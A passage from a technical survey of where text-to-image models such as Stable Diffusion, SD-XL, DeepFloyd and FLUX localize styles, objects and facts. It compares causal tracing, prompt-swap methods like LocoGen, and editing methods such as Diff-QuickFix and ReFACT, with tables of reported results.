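The architecture limits what the first attention layer can contribute. Suppose the caption is "a blue car" and the noise is on "blue". The layer receives word embeddings that include position information. Its output at "blue" is a weighted sum over "a" and "blue", where each word contributes its own embedding, normalised and multiplied by two matrices. So the only clean information about "blue" that the experimenters can restore there is a transformed version of the word's own embedding.

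Restoring this output puts the undamaged word back into the network. The knowledge of what blue looks like could still be in any later layer of the encoder, or in the UNet. A name of several tokens adds one step, because this is the first layer that can combine "Van" and "Gogh". But combining them only identifies the painter, and the network still has to compute what the painter's pictures look like.

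*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that combining tokens is an important part of what a text encoder does. The researchers studied three newer image generators and replaced each token's final vector with its average over unrelated sentences, which removed information about the rest of the prompt. Images were about as good as usual if the averages preserved which tokens formed a word and where the word stood in the prompt. However, the averaged vectors had passed through every layer of the encoder, so the result doesn't show that the first layer is enough.

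If later layers also matter, the trace may have missed them because Basu and colleagues restored one layer at a time. That method would have hidden the MLP effect in GPT-2 XL too. If several of CLIP's MLP layers work out together what "Van Gogh" refers to, restoring any one of them could miss their effect.

Later restorations also come too late to repair the rest of the prompt. By block 5, the words after "Van Gogh", the end token and the filler tokens have already attended to the damaged name in five blocks, and the UNet will receive all of their vectors. Restoring the first layer leaves 11 blocks in which these tokens can attend to the repaired name. Damage enters CLIP only once, at the input, which favours restorations near the input, whereas BLIP's repeated cross-attention favoured restorations near the output.

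Tracing can give less clear results in CLIP. *Overcoming Generic Knowledge Loss with Selective Parameter Update* (2023) describes a trace that used CLIP's text and image encoders without an image generator and measured the similarity between their outputs. Restoring activations often did not raise the similarity at all.

*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) used a different method that gives a more direct view of the later layers. The researchers stopped the text encoder partway, passed the hidden states of all tokens through its final normalisation step, and had the image generator produce an image from them. They did this at every fourth layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and in DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder.

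In DeepFloyd, common animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, while accurate images of rare ones such as the dik-dik antelope came mostly from the top layers. Prompts for rare animals often produced a generic animal first, then one of the right general kind, and finally the right species. Recognisable celebrity faces also appeared only in the last layers. The progression was less gradual in Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, where the first meaningful image already looked much like the final animal and later layers mainly refined it.

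Toker and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge is spread over layers. But the image generator learned to draw from the encoder's final output, so it may fail to draw a dik-dik from an early layer that already identifies one. Still, the refinement in CLIP's later layers suggests that they do more than copy the first layer's output.

Meng and colleagues' experiment with frozen MLP layers would test this in CLIP. An experimenter would restore the first attention output at "Gogh" while keeping all the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The image should still look like a Van Gogh if the first layer had already retrieved the style, but not if it had only restored the name.

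### Replacing the output for one phrase with the output for another

Basu and colleagues used their result to design Diff-QuickFix, an editing method that changes one matrix in the first self-attention layer. This matrix, *W*_out, multiplies the weighted sum of the tokens to give the layer's output.

To remove Van Gogh's style, Basu and colleagues pair the phrase "Van Gogh" with the phrase "Painting". The key *k* is the vector that reaches *W*_out at the last token of "Van Gogh". The target *v* is what the original matrix produces for "Painting". With several such pairs, numbered by *i*, the method looks for the matrix *W* that minimises

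Σᵢ ‖*Wk*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ‖² + λ‖*W* − *W*₀‖²

where *W*₀ is the original matrix. This is the same objective as MultEdit's, summed over several pairs, and the regulariser λ again keeps the new matrix close to the original. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to *W* is zero:

Σᵢ (*Wk*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)*k*ᵢᵀ + λ(*W* − *W*₀) = 0

Collecting the terms that contain *W* gives

*W*(λ*I* + Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ) = λ*W*₀ + Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ

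and therefore

*W* = (λ*W*₀ + Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ)(λ*I* + Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The edit needs no training and no images.

A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Let *W*₀ be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let *k* = (1, 0), *v* = (0, 1) and λ = 0.01. The first bracket is then the matrix with rows (0.01, 0) and (1, 0.01). The second is the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), and its inverse has rows of about (0.99, 0) and (0, 100). Their product is

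*W* ≈ [0.01, 0; 0.99, 1]

with a semicolon between the two rows. The key (1, 0) now produces about (0.01, 0.99), very close to the target. The vector (0, 1), which is at right angles to the key, still produces (0, 1). But (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the key, used to produce itself and now produces about (0.01, 1.39). So the edit is safe for other phrases only if their keys point in quite different directions from the edited one.

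### How well the first-layer edits work

Basu and colleagues applied Diff-QuickFix to each of the encoder's 12 self-attention layers in turn, to remove styles and objects and to update facts. They used CLIP to score the images against the concept the edit should have removed, so a low score meant success. The score fell when they edited layer 0 but stayed high when they edited any other layer.

They also updated five facts, including the US president, the British monarch and the captain of England's Test cricket team. The model had learned that the president was Donald Trump, and the edit changed this to Joe Biden.

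| Images compared with | CLIP score before | CLIP score after |
|---|---|---|
| The outdated fact | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| The correct fact | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Before the edit, an image of the right person scored 0.28 and an image of the wrong one 0.22, so these differences mean the edit reversed almost the whole gap.

The method could also remove many concepts at once. After a single edit covering 50 artists, the average score between the images and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. In tests with ten concepts, removing one left the scores for the other nine almost unchanged.

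Each edit takes about a second or less, while two methods that fine-tune the UNet take roughly six minutes. The researchers call this a thousandfold speedup, although six minutes is only 360 times as long as one second.

The limits of the edits are consistent with the idea that the edited layer handles names. After Basu and colleagues removed "Van Gogh", most paraphrases and misspellings no longer produced the style, but "Starry night painting", which refers to one of his best-known works without using his name, still did. Similarly, when they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. The model evidently kept its knowledge of how these things look but lost one way of accessing it. Basu and colleagues note that the edit doesn't remove concepts from the UNet, and that a carefully optimised prompt might bring them back.

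The edits add to the trace's evidence that later layers depend much more on the first attention layer's output than on the original embedding. After an edit at layer 0, the original embedding of "Gogh" is still in the residual stream, where later layers could in principle use it, yet the style disappears. In the trace, the noise on the embedding also stayed in the residual stream after restoration, yet the style came back. The first layer therefore seems to be the main route by which a name enters CLIP's text encoder, which is a different finding from knowledge about the name being stored there.

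### ReFACT: edits that work at every layer

In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) edited the text encoder of the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they changed the second matrix of an MLP layer. They used ROME's formula and its way of computing the key.

They had to find the new value differently, because CLIP doesn't output a next word whose probability they could raise. To make "The President of the United States" mean Joe Biden, they searched for an MLP output that brings the encoder's final end-token vector for that phrase close to its vector for "Joe Biden". The output also has to keep the phrase's vector further from the vectors for "Donald Trump" and for unrelated captions such as "A cat".

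The method was tested on two sets of edits. One changes the model's default assumptions, for example by making roses blue. The other, RoAD, is a new set of 100 edits that change who fills a role or what an object looks like. CLIP was used as a classifier to check whether each image fitted the new description better than the old one.

| | Default assumptions | RoAD |
|---|---|---|
| Edited layer | 9 | 7 |
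| Success on the edited prompt | 98.2% | 93.4% |
| Success on related prompts | 88.0% | 86.8% |
| Unrelated prompts left unchanged | 79.2% | 95.4% |

The unedited model scored at most 6.2% on the first two measures. An earlier method that edits the UNet's cross-attention layers did worse than ReFACT on all three measures, but it succeeded on 83.2% of the edited prompts in the first set. So such an edit can also work outside the text encoder.

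Arad and colleagues chose layers 7 and 9 after trying layers 0 to 10 on separate validation examples. Some of those results are:

| Edited MLP layer | Defaults: edited prompt | Defaults: related prompts | RoAD: edited prompt | RoAD: related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5% | 68.3% | 100% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 73.0% | 100% | 88.2% |
| 7 | 94.0% | 71.7% | 100% | 97.0% |
| 9 | 94.5% | 77.1% | 100% | 91.9% |
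| 10 | 99.0% | 80.1% | 99.6% | 90.6% |

No layer fell below 91% on the edited prompt in either set. The RoAD validation set has only ten entries, so its small differences between layers mean little. Still, the overall pattern clearly contradicts the idea that only the first layer of this encoder can be edited.

The best layer to edit also depends on the kind of edit. When Arad and colleagues tried to change people's facial expressions in the images, using six emotions, editing the lower layers had more effect than editing the deeper ones. They suggest that the lower layers encode more information about emotions. We would not expect this difference if every attribute were stored in the same location.

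Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, edit several of the encoder's MLP layers together, from the shallowest to the deepest, because one matrix can hold only a limited number of changes. They report successful edits of up to 1,000 concepts.

### Why one method fails where the other succeeds

Diff-QuickFix failed at layers 1 to 11, while ReFACT worked at every layer tested. The two methods change different matrices, but the difference in results probably has more to do with how they choose the new output. No one seems to have compared them on the same matrix.

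At layer 5, Diff-QuickFix makes the attention layer produce its ordinary output for "Painting" in response to "Van Gogh". This changes one term in the residual stream, but the terms from the five earlier blocks still encode Van Gogh. ReFACT instead searches for an output that changes the encoder's final result, and that output can be large enough to outweigh the other terms. Diff-QuickFix's failures therefore show that the ordinary contribution of one later attention layer is too small to replace a concept. They don't show that these layers are unimportant, and they don't test the MLP layers.

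ReFACT's success at a layer is equally poor evidence that the layer stores the fact. The mismatch between tracing and editing that Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J is more extreme in CLIP, where tracing identifies one layer but editing works in at least 11. The edits don't show where the encoder normally determines who the president is. This is unlikely to happen in the first attention layer, which can only add up separate contributions from "President", "United" and "States" before any MLP layer has processed them together. Basu and colleagues edited several prompts of this kind but traced none.

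Both methods also require a target that the model can already generate. Diff-QuickFix copies the layer's output for an existing phrase, and ReFACT imitates the encoder's output for one. Arad and colleagues found that ReFACT alone could not introduce a president whom the model had not been trained on. They first had to fine-tune the model on pictures of the new person, attached to a new token, and could then edit "The President of the United States" to match that token.

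## Later image generators: SD-XL, DeepFloyd and diffusion transformers

Causal tracing was less informative on the image generators that followed the early versions of Stable Diffusion. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, from the group that had traced Stable Diffusion, tested newer models and could no longer find a single causal state in the text encoder. The paper instead used a method that gives a few layers a different prompt, and later studies of diffusion transformers use variants of it. These experiments show which layers a model needs to act on a word in the prompt, but they are weaker evidence of where the model stores knowledge about that word.

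### Tracing SD-XL and DeepFloyd

The researchers traced Stable Diffusion 2.1, SD-XL, DeepFloyd and OpenJourney, a model fine-tuned on images from the generator Midjourney. SD-XL and DeepFloyd gave different results from the early versions:

| Model | Text encoder | Causal states in the text encoder | Causal states in the UNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | One CLIP encoder | One | Many |
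| SD-XL | Two CLIP-type encoders | No single state | About 5% of layers |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | No single state | No strong ones |

The researchers count SD-XL's UNet as another case of distributed knowledge, although tracing singles out one layer in 20, which narrows the search considerably. The share may be low simply because the network is large. SD-XL's UNet has 70 cross-attention layers, compared with 16 in the early versions, so each layer probably contributes less to the image, and restoring one will less often make the image match the caption. A larger restoration window might also reveal causal states in DeepFloyd.

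The researchers conclude that a text encoder has a single causal state only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. This doesn't explain the pattern, and the two exceptions may have different causes. In SD-XL, the UNet receives vectors from two text encoders. If the noise damages "Van Gogh" in both, restoring the first layer of one leaves the name damaged in the other. Restoring the first layer of both at once would test whether this accounts for the SD-XL result.

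DeepFloyd's encoder, T5, lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the last token of a name may not be the most important. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested this in FLUX, a newer generator that also uses T5. They kept the encoder's final vectors for chosen tokens, replaced all the others with vectors from a prompt of padding tokens, and generated an image. One or two tokens usually carried the meaning of a whole word or name, but they could be anywhere in it. For example, of the tokens in "pelican", only the middle one, "lic", produced a pelican. A trace of T5 that restores only the last subject token could therefore miss the token that carries the meaning.

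In CLIP and Gemma, two encoders that process text from left to right, the final token consistently carried the meaning. This fits Sharma and colleagues' explanation of why recall happens at the last subject token, but the experiment tested the encoders' outputs, not the layers where recall takes place.

### LocoGen: a different prompt for a few layers

The new method, LocoGen, needs no noise. To find the layers that give an image its style, the researchers generate "a house in the style of Van Gogh" but feed the vectors for "a painting" to a few neighbouring cross-attention layers, while the others receive the original prompt. If the style disappears, those few layers are "controlling layers" for style.

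The swap changes both the keys and the values in a window of *m* adjacent cross-attention layers. A network with *M* such layers has *M* − *m* + 1 possible windows. The researchers try each one and average the CLIP scores over several prompts. For styles and objects, they compare the image with the original prompt, so the window with the lowest average identifies the controlling layers. For facts, the second prompt is the new answer, such as "Joe Biden" for "the President of the United States". They compare the image with that answer, so the window with the highest average identifies the layers. They use the smallest window that moves the score past a threshold.

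LocoGen tests only neighbouring layers, which keeps the search short. There are about 12.1 million ways to choose five of SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers, but only 66 windows of five neighbours. But LocoGen can't find distant layers that work together.

### Why cross-attention matters in one test and not in the other

Restoring a cross-attention layer rarely brought back a style in Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet LocoGen removes styles in version 1.5 by changing the prompt at a small group of these layers. Restoration tests whether one layer is enough to produce the style when all the others receive a damaged prompt, while LocoGen tests whether the style still appears when only a few layers receive a prompt that doesn't name it.

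Suppose a style becomes visible when the cross-attention layers' contributions add up to at least 5. In the clean run, the controlling layers contribute 4 and the others contribute 4 between them, for a total of 8. LocoGen removes the controlling layers' contribution, which leaves only 4, so the style disappears. In the restored run, the total starts near 0, and restoring the controlling layers raises it only to about 4. The style doesn't come back, so the controlling layers look unimportant in this test even though removing them erased the style.

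LocoGen therefore resembles the opposite experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, which copies corrupted activations into a clean run to find necessary components. The LocoGen researchers call what their method measures a direct effect and what restoration measures an indirect effect. In statistics, a direct effect usually means one that doesn't pass through any intermediate variable. LocoGen's effect isn't direct in that sense, because a changed layer still influences the image through later layers and denoising steps.

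LocoGen also avoids the main problem with the UNet trace, which is that it copies picture content from another run. LocoGen changes only the text that a layer receives, and the layer combines that text with the picture in its own run. It leaves the empty-prompt prediction used for guidance unchanged. But LocoGen can test only cross-attention layers. It could not detect a residual block that turns the name "Van Gogh" into swirling brushstrokes, because such a block has no prompt input to replace.

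### Where styles, objects and facts take effect

The table gives the first layer of the window that had the largest effect:

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | Depends on the prompt | 6 (British monarch), 12 (US president) |

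The window was two layers wide in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In SD-XL, it was three layers for style and five for objects. The paper's main text gives three layers for facts in SD-XL, but a figure caption gives five, so it is unclear whether the same three layers control both facts and style.

The numbering is also ambiguous. The researchers count 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but their list of layers to probe has 32 entries because it lists each layer's key and value matrices separately. The 8 in the table could be a layer number, which would put the window for style in the up blocks, or a position in the list, in which case the window would cover the two matrices of a single layer in the third down block.

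OpenJourney has the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the researchers infer that the locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. But Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar UNet to version 1.5, and its locations for objects and facts are different. OpenJourney may match version 1.5 because fine-tuning left most of the original weights nearly unchanged.

LocoGen tests facts by feeding the name "Joe Biden" to the selected layers and checking whether he appears in the image. Layers that control whom the model draws can pass this test even if the text encoder's output already identifies the officeholder, so the results don't show where the model stores who the president is.

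Five people also compared 132 pairs of images, one from the ordinary model and one with a different prompt at the controlling layers. The researchers report that the change was visible in 92.58% of cases. This figure counts every rating above 1 on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change). The share of ratings of 4 or 5 was much lower for styles:

| Attribute | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 4 or 5 |
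|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.3% | 37.5% |
| Objects | 92.2% | 62.2% |
| Facts | 100% | 86.7% |

The study left out DeepFloyd and showed raters no images with the prompt changed at other layers. It therefore confirms that the chosen layers have an effect, but the evidence that other layers have less effect comes from the CLIP scores.

### LocoEdit and its failure with T5

The researchers then made the change permanent by editing the key and value matrices of the controlling layers. Their method, LocoEdit, uses the same formula, including the regulariser λ, as Diff-QuickFix, the group's earlier edit to the text encoder. For the last subject token in a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", each edited matrix gives nearly the same output as the original matrix gave for the corresponding token in "a house in the style of a painting".

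The formula gives an exact answer because these matrices act directly on the prompt vectors, with no non-linear step in between. The residual blocks and other layers found by tracing the UNet don't allow such a simple solution.

LocoEdit removed styles, altered trademarked characters such as Snoopy and updated facts in all the models except DeepFloyd. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was about as good as Diff-QuickFix at removing styles, better at updating facts and slightly worse at changing objects. The edits had little effect on unrelated prompts. The average CLIP score on 320 of these prompts was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after style edits and 29.40 after object edits.

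These successful edits add little evidence that LocoGen identified the right layers. LocoEdit makes the selected layers respond to "Van Gogh" as if the word were "painting", and LocoGen had already produced nearly the same effect by changing those layers' input. The researchers found that, for some objects and facts, editing the selected layers worked better than editing all layers. A comparison with other small groups of layers would be more informative, since Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed in layers other than the one identified by tracing.

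In DeepFloyd, LocoGen could find controlling layers for individual prompts, but editing those layers with LocoEdit produced meaningless images. The researchers suggest that T5 spreads information about "Van Gogh" over tokens other than the last subject token, the only one LocoEdit changes. They add that editing all the tokens could destroy too much other information.

The results from Kaplan and colleagues suggest a slightly different explanation. When they removed the tokens that didn't carry a name's meaning by themselves, 98% of the images that had matched their prompts still did. The information may therefore be concentrated in one or two tokens of the name. LocoEdit may have changed the wrong one, in which case an edit to the right token might work.

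Neither explanation accounts for the meaningless images, because an edit that missed the important token should have left an ordinary Van Gogh picture. The edit must also have disturbed the layers' responses to other tokens. One possible cause is the regulariser λ, which the researchers set to 0.01 for every model. The right value depends on the size of the prompt vectors, and T5's vectors may differ in size from CLIP's.

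### Written words and the nearest thing to restoration

Diffusion transformers replace the UNet with a stack of transformer blocks. Some, such as PixArt-α and SANA, still have cross-attention layers that all receive the same prompt vectors, so LocoGen's prompt swap works on them unchanged. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention, in which prompt tokens and image tokens attend to each other and every layer updates both. An experimenter therefore can't simply insert the text encoder's output for another prompt at a later layer, because the earlier layers have already changed the prompt vectors.

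In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that control written words in an image. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the word to be written, such as two signs with different text. In Stable Diffusion 3, they ran the model on the second prompt and saved the keys and values of the text tokens. Then, while generating an image from the first prompt, they replaced the keys and values at one layer with the saved ones. In SD-XL and DeepFloyd, they fed the second prompt to the selected layer, as LocoGen does.

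Only a few layers strongly affected the words written in the image: layer 10 of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3, layer 17 of 22 in DeepFloyd, and layers 55–57 of 70 in SD-XL. DeepFloyd therefore has a consistent location for written words, even though its locations for styles and facts vary with the prompt.

An automatic text reader scored how well the characters in each image matched the old and new words:

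| | SD-XL | DeepFloyd | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old word, before the change | 0.354 | 0.554 | 0.544 |
| New word, before the change | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.231 |
| Old word, after the change | 0.194 | 0.260 | 0.266 |
| New word, after the change | 0.324 | 0.475 | 0.333 |

The old word's initial score is a rough measure of how well each model can write a requested word. Relative to that score, the change recovered about 80% of the possible gain for the new word in SD-XL, 75% in DeepFloyd and 33% in Stable Diffusion 3. So the layer in Stable Diffusion 3 seems necessary for writing the old word but is only partly sufficient for writing a new one.

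In SD-XL, layer 55 had almost no effect by itself, raising the new word's score from 0.19 to 0.20. Layers 55 and 56 together raised it to 0.30, all three layers to 0.32, and all 70 cross-attention layers to 0.34. As with the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a test that restored only a single layer could have missed the site.

Staniszewski and colleagues also ran a control on SD-XL that most of the editing experiments lack. They fine-tuned only layers 55–57 to improve the model's spelling, then did the same with other groups of three neighbouring layers. Training the other groups gave clearly worse results, and in some cases made the model worse than before, so the choice of layers matters for this kind of training.

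The experiment on Stable Diffusion 3 comes close to causal tracing, but it swaps one intact prompt for another instead of adding noise. No published study appears to have run the original noise-and-restore experiment on a diffusion transformer.

Such an experiment would have to account for the text tokens attending to the developing image through joint attention, since their saved keys and values could carry parts of that image into another run. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, even padding tokens carry meaningful information during denoising, although the text encoder may have put none there. Any leak through layer 10 seems small, however, because when Staniszewski and colleagues used a second prompt with a different background as well as a different word, the image kept the first prompt's background.

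### Attention contributions in PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, searched for six kinds of knowledge: artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. They first ranked a model's blocks by attention contribution, which here means how much each prompt token adds to each position in the picture. Basu and colleagues had used the same measure to follow information through LLaVA. They averaged it over picture positions, prompts and random seeds, then selected the *K* blocks with the highest scores for the tokens that name the target.

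A token can contribute a large vector that has no effect on the final image, so the researchers checked the selected blocks by giving them a different prompt. When the prompt was "the Batman walking through a desert", those blocks received "a character walking through a desert". In FLUX, they ran both prompts and copied the text tokens' vectors from the neutral run into the selected blocks of the Batman run. If Batman disappeared from the image, the model needed those blocks to draw him.

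This method differs from causal tracing with a noised input because it takes contribution scores from an ordinary run, and its swap removes information instead of restoring it. The results show where a name influences the picture, but not which weights store Batman's appearance.

The important blocks formed a narrow group in SANA, which has 10 blocks in this study, but were more spread out in PixArt-α, which has 28. Changing the prompt at only two of FLUX's 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. Animals were much harder to remove from FLUX than characters, landmarks or celebrities.

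Concepts of the same kind also differed in how localised they were. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists tested. The paper presents Picasso's style as an example of a localised one, but removing it typically required six to eight blocks, more than for most artists. Van Gogh's required about 12, which is 43% of the network.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that simple, abstract styles need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. They support this with sample images and GPT-4o's judgement of whether the groups of artists matched known features of their styles. GPT-4o's judgement is weak evidence, because a language model can probably find a plausible pattern in almost any grouping. PixArt-α may instead reproduce some artists' styles only faintly, which would make those styles easier to remove. Comparing artists whose styles the model reproduces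 equally well would help separate the two explanations.

To test the ranking, Zarei and colleagues compared it with a search over every window of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best window lowered the CLIP score by 0.0232, and the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.0194. Ranking blocks by attention contribution therefore achieved about 84% of the effect with roughly one twenty-eighth of the computation, but it doesn't always find the most important blocks.

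They also fine-tuned PixArt-α to forget artists' styles. Updating five selected blocks removed the styles about as well as updating all 28 and did less damage to other concepts. But updating fewer blocks might do less damage whichever blocks are chosen. Without a comparison with five other blocks, as in the fine-tuning test on SD-XL, the result is weak evidence that these five are special.

### Attributes that the prompt leaves open

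Prompt swaps can locate only what the prompt mentions. The prompt "a photo of a person" does not specify the person's sex, and for that attribute Zaleska and colleagues had found that probing and steering Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked better at self-attention than at cross-attention. Steering after self-attention also worked better for age and race. For age, the discrepancy from an even split between groups was 0.752 without steering, 0.612 with steering after cross-attention and 0.273 with steering after self-attention.

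They used the same approach in two larger models. In a 20-block version of SANA, they steered the sex of the people in the images through six self-attention layers. In SD-XL, they used the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which typically produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They ranked the 70 self-attention layers by how accurately a probe could tell Obama from the others, then steered 100 images towards him:

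| Steered layers | Images changed to Obama | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 chosen at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The probes clearly helped to find effective layers, but the 51% for random layers suggests that many others can also influence the choice.

This complicates LocoGen's finding that the president's identity in SD-XL can be controlled from cross-attention layer 45, because that experiment supplied a name. With the ordinary prompt, SD-XL has no single answer to retrieve, and the starting noise helps determine which president it draws. The layers where a supplied name can control the identity may differ from those that determine it when the prompt names no one.

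Zaleska and colleagues argue that the two cases involve different mechanisms. They trained probes to tell whether the model had drawn a man by default or because the prompt asked for one, and did the same for women. The probes were right 62% of the time for men and 71% for women, where guessing would give 50%. But a probe could succeed by detecting traces of the prompt's extra word in the activations. In another of their tests, steering directions learned from specific prompts and from general prompts balanced the sexes about equally well, with discrepancies of 0.087 and 0.089 respectively. So the two mechanisms probably overlap, at least in how they represent sex.

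### Circuit tracing in FLUX

*DifFRACT* (June 2026) follows the computation in FLUX at a finer scale than whole layers. It trains transcoders, which are wide networks that imitate an MLP layer using only a few active units at a time. These units, called features, are often easier to interpret than the original neurons. For example, one responds to red areas of a picture and another to the word "dog". Holding the attention patterns fixed makes it possible to calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a chosen later one.

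They did this for 20 picture features at each of the four denoising steps in a fast version of FLUX. Text tokens accounted for 89.9% of the contributions at the first step and 5.4% at the last. An intervention confirmed the change, since suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

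The exact timing depends on the attribute. Staniszewski and colleagues got better results when they swapped the word after the first few steps. Those steps set the overall layout, so a later swap preserved more of the picture and still changed the writing.

The closest result to factual recall in FLUX concerns colours. Asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one, so it must be using an association that the prompt doesn't state. The researchers found text features linked to red that were active at the words "stop sign" and contributed to the red feature in the picture. They tested eight prompts of this kind with 30 seeds each:

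| Suppressed features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| The red picture feature | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| The red feature and three text features chosen from the circuit | 82.1% | 13.8% |
| The red feature and three text features often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |

The last two rows didn't differ in colour by a statistically significant amount, so the circuit's main advantage was that it damaged fewer objects. But both sets worked much better than suppressing the red picture feature alone, which supports the idea that the association with red comes partly from the text tokens.

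All the text features in this test came from MLP layers in the first eight blocks, but the researchers built transcoders only for MLP layers and could not have found a similar feature in an attention layer. This weakens the resemblance to the early site in language models, where MLP layers at the subject's tokens supply its properties. T5 may also have added "red" to the vectors for "stop sign" before FLUX received them. The circuits leave out FLUX's last 38 blocks, so they can't show whether the model also uses the association there.
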